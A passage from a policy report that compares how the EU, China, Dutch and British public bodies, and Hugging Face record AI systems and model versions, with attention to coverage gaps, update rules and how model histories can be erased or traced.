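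It is unclear whether the duty to register was also delayed. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, points out that legislators delayed the article that summarises providers' duties, including registration, but not the article that creates the duty to register. Read literally, the law has required providers to register since 2 August 2026. A provider could argue that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Providers also have nowhere to register yet, since the Commission is not expected to open the database until the second half of 2027.

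A visitor who reaches the trial site from a search engine might take its test entries for real ones. A small label marks the site as a "POC", or proof of concept, but the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it "the official database". Its 23 systems include one from a provider called "High Risk Test CY". Its 22 uses include entries that apparently show the police department of The Hague and a Stockholm border agency using the same education software, and Germany's federal police using a recalled chatbot.

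The delay also affects which systems will be listed in the database. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new rules apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, if one unit is lawfully on the market by then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that this gives companies an incentive to release their riskier systems early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, including Sortwell, but a private employer's hiring software might stay out of the database indefinitely.

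This also gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor. The amendment does not define a significant change in design, and the test is worded differently from the one for a substantial modification. Without a public list of versions, outsiders will struggle to tell whether an old system still has the design that qualified it for the exemption.

### General-purpose models

The database covers AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, which the European Commission treats as components. A large language model would therefore have no entry of its own, however many people used it. Annex VIII also has no field for the model a system is built on, so Brightmoor could complete Sortwell's entry without naming the open model it started from.

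Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a separate list of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that meet the test for "systemic risk", and to keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the test. The Act originally presumed that a model did so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The Commission can change this figure and also designate models for other reasons, such as how autonomously they can act.

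Article 52 sets no deadline for the first list and does not specify what each entry must contain. A list of names without versions, hashes or dates would satisfy it. One name could then cover dozens of models, as with GPT-3. Even if the list identified each version exactly, someone affected by a high-risk system could not use it to find out which model the system ran on, because the database of systems does not record that.

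## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

China requires AI products to name the model they run on, a link that the EU's database lacks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has taken filings for individual algorithms since 2022 and for generative AI services, such as chatbots, since 2023. The latest official count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告(2026年9月至10月)* (2026), is 1,245 filed generative services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter procedure for products that use someone else's filed model.

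### Who has to file, and when

The 2022 rules, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), cover algorithms that generate, recommend, rank or filter information for users in mainland China, as well as those that dispatch work or make decisions. A provider has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase. Trivium China's study of the filings, *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, interprets the requirement as covering any tool that could significantly affect the general public.

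A provider must file within 10 working days of launching the service. If the filed information changes, the provider has 10 working days to update the filing, and if it closes the service, it has 20 working days to withdraw the filing. The authorities have 30 working days to accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

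A provider that ignores these duties first gets a warning and an order to comply. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan and stop it from updating the information on its service. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but a news or video app that cannot post anything new would quickly lose users.

In January 2023 a second set of rules, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022, reproduced in AGORA), extended filing to services that generate or alter text, speech, images or video. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), explains that both the providers of these services and their "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind another firm's service, have to file.

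The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. The draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, but according to the Library of Congress (2023), the final text limits this requirement to services that meet the public opinion or social mobilization test. The measures, reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Models that a company uses only internally therefore stay off the list, as they do in New York.

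Companies have to complete the filing before they offer a language model to the public, according to ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案,国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). For filing, changes and withdrawal, the measures refer to the 2022 rules. Read literally, they would let a company launch a chatbot and file ten working days later. But Bit Wise explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, that the procedure for generative models has little in common with the older one despite the shared wording.

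| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 2022 rules, extended in January 2023 | 2023 interim measures | CAC notices; the measures do not mention it |
| Who applies | Providers that meet the public opinion test, and suppliers of deep synthesis technology | Providers of public generative services that meet the same test | Providers of products that directly call a filed model |
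| Authority | National or provincial regulator | CAC, through the local regulator | Local regulator |
| Timing | Within 10 working days after launch | The same on paper, before launch in practice | No deadline in the notices |

Sortwell, the hypothetical repair-ranking service, would probably fall outside all three procedures. The housing office uses it internally, and its ranking of letters about leaks is unlikely to sway public opinion, even if that ranking leads to a ceiling collapse.

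### What developers submit and what the public can read

To file an algorithm, a provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Because the rules list the text for publication separately, the self-assessment evidently stays with the regulator. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used the registry's user manual to find out how it worked.

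Generative services also need a security assessment. Inspectors can require a provider to explain the sources, types and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. The Chinese state can therefore learn a good deal about a model's provenance and testing, but it does not have to publish any of this.

Anyone can look up algorithm filings on the CAC's filing website, according to the China Justice Observer. The CAC and its local offices also publish notices of new filings for generative services. The published details include each service's name, the company that filed it, the filing number and the date. The rules do not require an entry to include a version number, a hash or the name of a parent model.

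At the end of 2025 the list had 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later, the number of filed services had risen by two-thirds and the number of registered applications had more than doubled.

These totals probably include services that are no longer operating. TMTPost's *国家网信办:截至6月30日,累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 filed services at the end of June. Yicai's *国家网信办:7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that the CAC added 124 in July and August, for a total of 1,112. The CAC added another 133 in September and October, for a total of 1,245. Each total is exactly the previous one plus the new filings, and the same is true of the registered applications. Either nobody withdrew a service in those four months, or the CAC keeps counting services after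 they close, which seems much more likely.

### The entry for Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, completed its first filing on 8 July 2026 under the number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, according to Kuai Keji's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了!Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026). The number begins with the place of filing and the name of the service, followed by eight digits that look like a date, 16 June 2025. If Apple applied then, the process took almost thirteen months, but the digits may have another meaning.

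The CAC published Apple's entry on 15 July, together with those of six other services that run on phones. The listed filer is Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), and the filing covered only Apple's phones. In the copy of the notice in Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), the list of services is a picture, so a researcher would have to convert it to text before tracking changes automatically.

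On 31 October Apple agreed with the Chinese company Alibaba to build Alibaba's Qwen model into Siri, the writing tools and the image-recognition features. Apple opened a test version to users in China on 4 November. Five days later, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that the filing now also covered Apple's tablets and laptops. Apple planned the full release for December.

The extension to new devices left a dated public record, so readers can compare the November notice with the one from July. Qwen's arrival probably affects users' answers more than the extension does, but according to ifeng and Kuai Keji, the November announcement covers only the devices. A second model may also be involved, since Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support. The published details do not show which features run on which model.

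### Products that call a filed model

A company whose product directly calls someone else's filed model, through a programming interface or in some other way, registers the product with the local regulator instead of repeating the full filing procedure. This is sensible because the model's provider has already gone through an assessment. Registration is now more common than filing. In September and October 2026, local regulators registered 224 applications, while the CAC completed 133 filings.

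The Cyberspace Administration of China requires generative AI applications and features that are already online to show which filed or registered service they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. They must give the model's name and a "filing number or launch number". The launch number is apparently the one a registered application receives, so an application might satisfy the national wording with its own number rather than the model's. Beijing's regulator is stricter and, in an August notice reprinted in Beijing Daily's *北京:新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), asks for the filed model's name and filing number, with no alternative.

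The 2022 rules require a company to display its own algorithm filing number and attach penalties to that duty. The duty to name an underlying model has a weaker legal basis, because it appears in the regulators' notices but the interim measures contain no article on it. A company would still be unwise to treat naming the model as optional, because the regulators that issue the notices also handle the company's registration.

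Suppose a property company in Beijing registers a chatbot for tenants that calls a filed model, and the chatbot tells a tenant that repairs to a sagging ceiling can wait. The tenant could read the model's name and number on the product page, look up the number in the public list, and learn which company filed the model. The EU's database would not let her trace the model to a company.

The link could be lost if the property company switched models after the accident, because it would have to show the new name but not keep the old one on the page. The link also works poorly for modified models. A company that trained an open model further for a public chatbot, as Brightmoor did for Sortwell, would probably need its own full filing, since it would no longer be calling the filed model directly. It would then display its own model's name, and tenants might never learn which model it started from.

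### Model updates

A provider must amend its filing only when the filed information changes, so a change to the model does not by itself require an amendment. If Brightmoor had filed a public chatbot and then sold it to Castellan Group, the provider's name would be wrong and the company would have 10 working days to correct it. New weights, a compressed copy or a different system prompt would not change the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application or the type of algorithm. Any of them could make the self-assessment report out of date, which might count as a change in the filed information, but the public cannot read that report.

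The 2023 rules on deep synthesis require a security assessment when a provider launches a new product, application or function online that could influence public opinion. They do not require the provider to publish the result or mark the update in its public entry.

The CAC's own figures suggest that updates rarely reach the list. In September and October 2026 it recorded a change to the filing information of only one generative service, out of the 1,112 on the list at the start of September. More than one of them very likely got a new model, or at least a new system prompt, in those two months. Some providers may have filed a new model as a separate service, which would put it among the 133 additions, but a reader would have to guess from the names that it had replaced an earlier one.

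The CAC alone decides what its lists contain, and neither the 2022 rules nor the interim measures require it to preserve old entries. Its dated notices still provide a partial history, and newspapers and websites reprint many of them, so the CAC could not change the whole record without anyone noticing. The notices can show when a service joined the list or when its filing expanded to cover laptops, but not which weights produced an answer on a particular date.

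### What researchers have learned from the lists

The filings have proved more useful for studying China's AI industry than for investigating a particular model. According to Trivium China, foreign investors and policymakers had little idea who was building generative AI in the country before DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025. The public filings already identified many of these developers. By April 2025 they listed 3,739 generative tools, as the study's author, Kendra Schaefer, discussed in Sinica Podcast's *Seeking the Next DeepSeek*. Their developers included Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, as well as hundreds of start-ups, state laboratories and government agencies.

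That figure is almost eleven times the 346 generative services that had completed filing by 31 March 2025, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). The two totals come from different filing tracks. Companies file each algorithm separately, and technology suppliers also file, so a single chatbot can account for several algorithm filings but only one service filing. The number of "registered models" in China is therefore ambiguous unless the list is specified.

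ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* used the registry to challenge the idea that the state directs the industry centrally. It found that private companies lead development and that the leading developers are working on specialised models rather than all following the same path. Developers cluster in particular regions, which the article attributes to local governments competing with subsidies and other financial support. Beijing had 279 filed services on 19 August 2026, about a quarter of the national total at the end of that month.

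These are reasonable uses of the data, but a filing shows only that a company completed a procedure. Filing counts give a chatbot with a hundred users the same weight as one with a hundred million, and they exclude models that never reach the Chinese public.

### Control of speech and licensing

The 2022 rules officially aim to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, to promote "Socialist core" values and to help internet services develop. According to the state-run Global Times, the regulator justified the deep synthesis filings by saying that criminals had used the technology to spread illegal information. Some of the rules would be welcome in any country, such as those that require delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, and forbid shops to use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

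Convergence Analysis nevertheless sees the registry as mainly a way to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. The legal texts largely support this reading. Providers of recommendation algorithms must promote "mainstream value orientations", and generative services may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A Chinese provider has to file if its service could influence public opinion or encourage people to act together, whereas New York's threshold is based on computing power and the EU's on the area of use.

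Whether filing amounts to a licence is more contested. The Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and the 2022 rules require the authorities to accept any filing whose materials are complete. The interim measures cover permits in a separate article, which applies to businesses that need one under other laws. Bit Wise describes a debate over whether China is putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand", and criticises the debate for focusing mostly on the wording of the rules.

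In practice, the generative AI filing works much like a licence, since a company needs it before launch. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Simple record-keeping would not normally require this much guidance. The average is longer than the 30 working days in the 2022 rules, although it may include time that companies spend correcting their documents. However, the CAC accepts so many services that it is clearly not using the procedure to keep the market small.

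App stores must check whether a deep synthesis service has completed its assessment and filing, and refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules. Regulators also act directly, and dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is nearly nine times the 1,586 filed services and registered applications at the end of June. Many of these products may not have needed to file, but a large part of China's AI market appears to be missing from the lists.

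## Registers of algorithms used by Dutch and British public bodies

Public bodies in the Netherlands and the UK publish entries in registers about the algorithms they use, from parking cameras to fraud checks. They write the entries themselves, whereas in New York and China the company that builds or offers the AI does. The first of these registers opened in 2020, so there is now some evidence of how well public bodies keep them.

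### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their city registers on 28 September 2020. Entries described what a system did, how staff used it, which datasets it was trained on, and how the city had checked it for bias and other risks. They also named the department and person responsible and gave residents a way to send feedback.

City departments published entries voluntarily, and the registers were small. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) counted five entries for Helsinki, mostly chatbots, and three for Amsterdam. One of Amsterdam's systems checked parked cars, and another estimated how likely it was that somebody was illegally renting out a home to tourists. The third, similar to the invented Sortwell service, searched complaints about public spaces for keywords and sent them to the right department. Amsterdam's head of public technology had promised that the register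 would eventually include all the city's algorithms, according to SF Magazine's *Opening a Window on Government AI*.

Between January and August 2021, Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's list. One described an experiment in which the city used gait recognition during the pandemic to monitor whether people kept 1.5 metres apart. The entry's page stayed online, but the register's homepage no longer linked to it, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why. Someone first visiting the register that autumn would probably not have learned about the experiment.

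### Floridi's case for the registers

The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the two registers in an editorial less than a month after they opened. He liked that they presented AI as a normal tool for running a city rather than as science fiction. He added that the cities could easily include more services, and that other cities could copy the idea and learn from each other which systems worked. He accepted that openness alone might not create trust, and he wanted residents to help design services as well as comment on them afterwards. He also argued that it did not matter whether anyone read the registers, because officials who knew somebody might be watching would make better decisions.

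Cath and Jansen called the registers a laudable first step but thought the praise for them was premature. The eight entries covered largely uncontroversial tasks, and none covered welfare or policing, where algorithms had done some of the worst damage. Earlier in 2021 the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

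The registers also left out systems that other organisations ran in the same streets. Amsterdam's parking entry did not cover commercial scanning cars, and its crowd-monitoring entry did not mention that the police had tested facial recognition in the same places. Cath and Jansen expected the most sensitive systems to stay out of the registers. They feared that a list of harmless ones would make residents more comfortable with government AI in general, an effect they called "ethics theater".

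Floridi's argument that officials behave differently when watched is weakest where publication is voluntary, because an official who can leave a system out has little reason to change. Cath and Jansen also asked whether cities should use AI for public services at all, a question no register can settle. Their narrower prediction, that contested systems would stay hidden, is easier to test now that the Netherlands and Britain have built national registers.

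### The Dutch national register

The Dutch government launched a national Algorithm Register in 2022. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) classifies it as voluntary, but government policy was that public bodies would publish all "impactful" AI systems by the end of 2025. Members of parliament, worried about slow progress, tabled several motions. In response, the ministries promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the same date, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

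The Algorithm Register lists each algorithm with a short description, a category, its status and any impact assessments. The form also includes questions about risks and the legal basis for using the system, according to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026).

The list shows to the minute when an entry was last changed, but not what changed. It also shows the version number of the form, such as "Publication Standard 1.0", which a reader could easily mistake for the version of the algorithm.

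The register has grown quickly, from 1,034 entries in July 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Das and Guha collected 1,507 that summer. Amsterdam had 69 entries in June. The dashboard also shows which municipalities have no entries. Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined.

By June, public bodies had classified 41 of the entries as high-risk AI, 653 as impactful and 757 as "other algorithms". More than half of the register therefore describes systems that their own users do not consider impactful. The remaining entries, nearly 700, describe systems that do affect people, far more than the two city registers listed.

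### Missing entries in the Netherlands

For its 2024 report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Dutch national audit office) asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had tried in the previous five years. They reported 433, of which 22, or 5%, were in the Dutch algorithm register.

That figure makes compliance look worse than it was, because only 120 of the 433 systems were in use and most of the rest were experiments or had ended. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, a minister said that public bodies did not have to register experiments that had no effect on citizens or businesses, or systems whose impact was mainly indirect. But even if all 22 registered systems were in use, more than four-fifths of the 120 in use were missing from the register. The gap could be larger, since the Rekenkamer did not check whether the organisations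 had reported all their systems.

Campaigners reached a similar conclusion two months later. Open State's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) estimated that the register contained 2% of impactful government algorithms after two years. That figure depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist. Open State also found that ministries had contributed only 4% of the entries, a figure that does not depend on that estimate.

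Progress since then has been uneven, even within one ministry. In a 2025 letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the finance ministry reported that customs had registered all 48 of its impactful algorithms. The tax office had dealt with 39 of its 84, grouping some together to make 35 entries. The agency that pays benefits would not finish until 2026, although benefits had been at the centre of the scandal that brought down the government. Another ministry planned to register all its impactful algorithms by the end of 2026, a year after the deadline in the government's policy.

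The number of high-risk systems in the register also looks low. In 2024 the 70 organisations judged 30 of their systems to be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. By June 2026 hundreds of organisations had joined the register, but it listed only 41 high-risk systems. Some of the original 30 may have been experiments that never went further. The Rekenkamer had also warned that organisations have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because they then avoid the Act's strict requirements.

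### The UK's transparency records

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. The standard is a template for describing an algorithmic tool, and public bodies publish the completed records on GOV.UK. Each record has a short summary for the general public and a second part that explains in more detail how the tool works, what data it uses, and what its risks and effects are. During the pilot, bodies shared the second part only on request, but they now publish both.

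The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments and some of the public bodies attached to them. They must record tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Councils and police forces may publish records voluntarily. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions for information that could, for example, hinder law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people cheat a process.

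The mandate greatly increased the number of records. In May 2025, Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* counted 59, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125. The latest figure is 155, from *Document type*, a technical page about the GOV.UK search index.

Getting British departments to publish records took more than an instruction from ministers. The official responsible for getting them to use the standard told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would submit records immediately, so her team drew up a plan for working with them. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. This is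 a better result than the Dutch ministries achieved, but it leaves out the public bodies attached to departments, and the departments themselves decided which tools belonged on the list.

Nobody outside the publishing body verifies the records, and there is no penalty for a missing one. Pi and colleagues note that a House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and a penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

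The records now include some contested systems. The list on *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* includes a tool that assesses the risk of fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, and others that assess how likely offenders are to reoffend. It also includes a mortgage calculator and many chatbots. Cath and Jansen's prediction, which was about voluntary city registers, has been less accurate where central government made publication compulsory.

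It is harder to estimate how many systems are still missing from the registers. Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, an inventory of government technology across Europe. They could confirm a match in the national register for only 9 of the inventory's 168 Dutch records and 6 of its 135 British ones. They warn that this does not prove the other systems are missing, because the two sources may use different names, dates or definitions. They matched 48 of the 65 Norwegian records, so the method can find matches, although the inventory may have relied more on Norway's own list.

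### Changes to a recorded tool

British public bodies have to update a record after a "substantive" change. The guidance gives three examples: a pilot goes into full use, the developers train or refine the tool with new data, or the process around the tool changes. Each body decides for itself whether a change is substantive, and the update has no fixed deadline.

Suppose the housing office that uses Sortwell is in a British city and has voluntarily published a record. The office should have updated the record when Brightmoor retrained the model on newer letters in March, because the training data had changed. None of the examples clearly covers the compressed copy in June or the instruction about damp in September. The office may not have known about those two changes, since a deployer relies on its supplier for the information it needs to keep its record current.

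The summaries of British records mention commercial services such as Amazon's Rekognition, which compares faces for the probation service, and Microsoft's Azure, which transcribes judges' spoken decisions. These names identify the supplier but not which version of its model was running on a particular day.

The list of British records shows less about changes than the Dutch one. Its search fields, set out in the GOV.UK data file *Algorithmic transparency records*, include the date of publication but not the date of the last change. The "ATRS version" field again refers to the form. Usefully, a tool's phase can be "Retired", so a public body can keep a record online after it stops using the tool, instead of removing it from the list as Amsterdam did.

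The phase given in a record is useful only if somebody updates it. In 2022 two police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published a record for DARAT, a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. They listed the tool's data sources and 46 risk factors, and wrote that an impact assessment would follow before the tool went into use. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the forces had not added the assessment or updated the record in any other way. The forces had put the tool on hold, but a reader could learn this only from other sources.

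### Who uses the entries

Those other sources included Amnesty International UK, whose 2025 report *Automated Racism* examined how British police use data and algorithms. Pi and colleagues cite the report as an example of a civil society group using register data to investigate the government. Amnesty therefore used the public records and also supplied a fact missing from one of them. This fits Cath and Jansen's expectation that scrutiny would fall to a few experts, campaigners and journalists, most of them short of money and time.

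In 2020 a coalition of civil society organisations won a court case against the Dutch government over an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. The court found that the system violated human rights standards. The coalition had no register to consult, because Amsterdam's had not yet opened, and the government had revealed little about how the system worked. Cath and Jansen doubted that Amsterdam would have listed such a system anyway. Even if it had, residents of the other cities where the government tried the system would have had no entry to read.

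In March 2026 the British government evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of its algorithms and trust in them, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is a doubtful measure of a register's success, because a reassuring but outdated record could also increase it. For example, DARAT's record might well have reassured a victim of domestic abuse that an impact assessment was coming.

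## Hugging Face: a catalogue with version control

The Dutch and British registers can show that somebody edited an entry, but not what happened to the algorithm. Hugging Face, an American company, keeps a dated history of the model files themselves. Its website is the largest public catalogue of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 1.86 million models there.

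Whoever uploads a model to Hugging Face writes its entry, and the company requires very little information. The version history is detailed, but the model's owner can erase most of it.

### How the site records changes

Every model has a repository, which is a folder of files. The site tracks the folder's history with Git, the program most software developers use to manage versions of their code. When the owner adds or edits files, Git stores the change as a commit, with the date, the author and a short message. Each commit's identifier is a hash computed from the files, the message and the previous commit's identifier. Altering an old commit would therefore change its identifier and those of all later commits.

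*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) presents the history of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a popular model from Meta, as a typical example. Its commits include edits to the description, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. Some of these edits can change the model's answers even though the weights stay the same.

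Git handles very large files poorly, so the repository holds only a small pointer with the weights' SHA-256 hash and size, and the site stores the weights separately. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* includes an example from April 2024, in which a commit replaced a weights file whose hash began 68d45e23 with one whose hash began 0bb7a168. Both files were 440,449,768 bytes long, so nobody could have told them apart by size. According to the commit message, the owner had only renamed some blocks of numbers in the file, which would not normally affect the model's answers. The hashes prove that the file changed, but a reader who wants to know why has to trust the message or compare the files.

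Hugging Face attributes each commit to an account. Owners can also sign their commits, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 2% of models have signed commits.

### Following a model or pinning a version

A repository can have several branches, which are separate lines of commits. The default branch, "main", moves forward with each new commit to it. Owners can attach a tag, such as "v1.0", to a particular commit.

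By default, Hugging Face's software downloads the latest version on the main branch. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the user can instead specify a revision, which may be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Specifying the hash is called pinning.

Suppose Brightmoor publishes Sortwell's weights on Hugging Face, and the housing office runs its own copy. If the office's software follows the main branch, it will pick up the new March weights the next time it downloads the model, perhaps after a routine restart. Nobody at the office has to approve the change or know about it. If the office has pinned a commit from February, it keeps the old weights and can later show exactly which files it used. But it will miss any corrections, so somebody has to check for updates and test them.

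A tag identifies a version less reliably than a commit hash. Owners can delete tags and create new ones, as Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* shows, so "v1.0" could refer to one set of weights in February and another in April. A contract or accident report should therefore give the full commit hash.

Pinning also covers only what is in the repository. If the housing office keeps its system prompt elsewhere, Hugging Face will have no record of the September instruction about damp. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) introduced storage "buckets" for files that change often and rarely need version control, such as the intermediate states of a model during training. A model's page can link to a bucket, but the files in it have no commits to pin.

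### What an owner can erase

An owner can remove a branch's history with a super-squash, which combines all its commits into one and permanently deletes the old versions of large files. Someone who had pinned an earlier commit without keeping a copy would probably be unable to download that commit again.

Squashing leaves a trace by default. In a test repository, meganariley's *test-squash*, the only commit has the message "Super-squash branch 'main' using huggingface_hub", which also appears beside every file. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* shows that the owner can supply a different message. One such as "Initial upload" would not arouse suspicion. A reader might then compare the commit date with the repository's creation date, because a model created in 2023 whose only commit is from 2026 has probably lost its history. This check does not work for models created before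 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began recording creation dates and gave that date to every model already on the site.

Owners can change or remove the record in other ways too:

| Owner's action | Effect on the history | What outsiders can still find |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes one large file | The pointer stays unless the owner also rewrites the history | The file's hash and size, but not the file |
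| Super-squashes a branch | Earlier commits and old large files disappear | One commit, and perhaps files left in old pull requests |
| Deletes a branch or tag | The name disappears, and the owner can reuse it | Nothing under the old name, unless they saved the commit's hash |
| Renames or transfers the repository | The files move to a new address | The new address, through a redirect |
| Makes the repository private | Outsiders lose access to all of it | An error message, "Repo not found" |
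| Deletes the repository | The whole history disappears permanently | An error message |

Pull requests, which are other users' proposals for changes, have their own commits, so they may accidentally preserve a file that the owner has squashed out of the main branch. The owner can delete these copies too.

An outsider cannot tell from an error message whether the owner has deleted a repository or made it private. This matters after an accident, because a private repository may still contain evidence that a court could order the owner to produce.

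Renaming is much less harmful. According to an answer in Hugging Face's forum, *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded to my organization?*, the site redirects visitors from the old address to the new one. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that an organisation can transfer a repository to another organisation if the person making the transfer has sufficient rights in both. When Castellan Group bought Sortwell in November, it could have taken over Brightmoor's repository this way. The address would then show Castellan as the owner, but the old commits would still show who made them.

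Most owners who erase history probably do it to save space, since old versions count towards an account's storage limit and extra public storage costs up to $12 per terabyte a month. Hugging Face suggests a super-squash to owners who want to reclaim space from old files. But according to a reply to *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* in the company's forum, repositories are meant to keep their history, and squashing is for reducing the number of commits, not for deleting data. The company could satisfy both aims by deleting the old weights but keeping a public list of their hashes and dates, which would take up almost no space.

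Owners can also restrict access without hiding a model. On a "gated" repository, users must share their username and email address with the owner before they can download the files. An outside investigator might therefore have to tell a company that they are examining its model.

### Model cards and family trees

A repository's description is called a model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that it cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training, data and test results. The card begins with machine-readable fields, including the licence, languages, training datasets and parent model. Cards are optional, as Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* notes, and an owner who writes one can leave out any part.

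The parent is recorded in the "base_model" field. If Brightmoor filled it in, Sortwell's page would link to the open model that Brightmoor started from, and visitors to that model's page could find Sortwell among its descendants. The site distinguishes four kinds of descendant: fine-tuned models, quantized copies, adapters (small sets of extra weights used with the parent) and merges of two or more parents.

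The site draws a family tree from these declarations. Laufer and colleagues describe the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 members over five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Elsewhere on the site, some lines of descent were almost 40 generations long.

Such a tree is useful when somebody finds a fault in a popular model. In 2024, *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, by Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, traced 52,227 language models to only 299 base models. If one of the 299 had a hidden flaw, most of the people who needed a warning would be using models with other names.

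However, the "base_model" field contains the parent's name, not a commit hash. If the parent's owner has replaced its weights twice, the tree does not show which of the three sets a descendant came from. This is a particular problem for adapters, because an adapter trained for one set of weights may behave differently with another. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software tracks or enforces this dependence.

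A separate field, "new_version", lets an owner link an old model to its successor. In Hugging Face's example, mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v3 links to a model ending in v4. The older model's name contains two version numbers that a newcomer could easily confuse, 0.1 for the Mistral parent and 3 for the model itself.

Nothing prevents an owner from naming the wrong parent or leaving the field blank. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that users have to take the information in model cards at face value. Some omissions are plainly oversights. davanstrien, a member of Hugging Face's staff, proposed adding the missing parent to a model that IBM had already released (*add base model metadata*) and to an Nvidia model (*Add base model metadata*). Both proposals succeeded. Correcting records by hand is practical for well-known models from large companies, but there are far too many others for the staff to check.

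### Names and version numbers

Owners often publish a new version of a model in a new repository, so the model's history may be scattered across several. To find out whether names help connect these versions, Ajibode and colleagues took a sample of 384 models, each from a different owner, and classified the parts of their names. They found 148 naming patterns. About 40% of the names included the base model and 34% the size, but only around 5% included a version.

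Ajibode and colleagues also searched the commit histories for changes in the hashes of weights files. For 40.87% of these changes, owners neither updated the version in the model's name nor mentioned the change in the documentation. Anyone following the main branch of such a model would receive new weights without notice. The researchers assumed that a new hash meant a new version, although they acknowledged that the effect on a model's answers could vary. Some of the unannounced changes may have made no difference to users, as with the renamed blocks in Hugging Face's own example.

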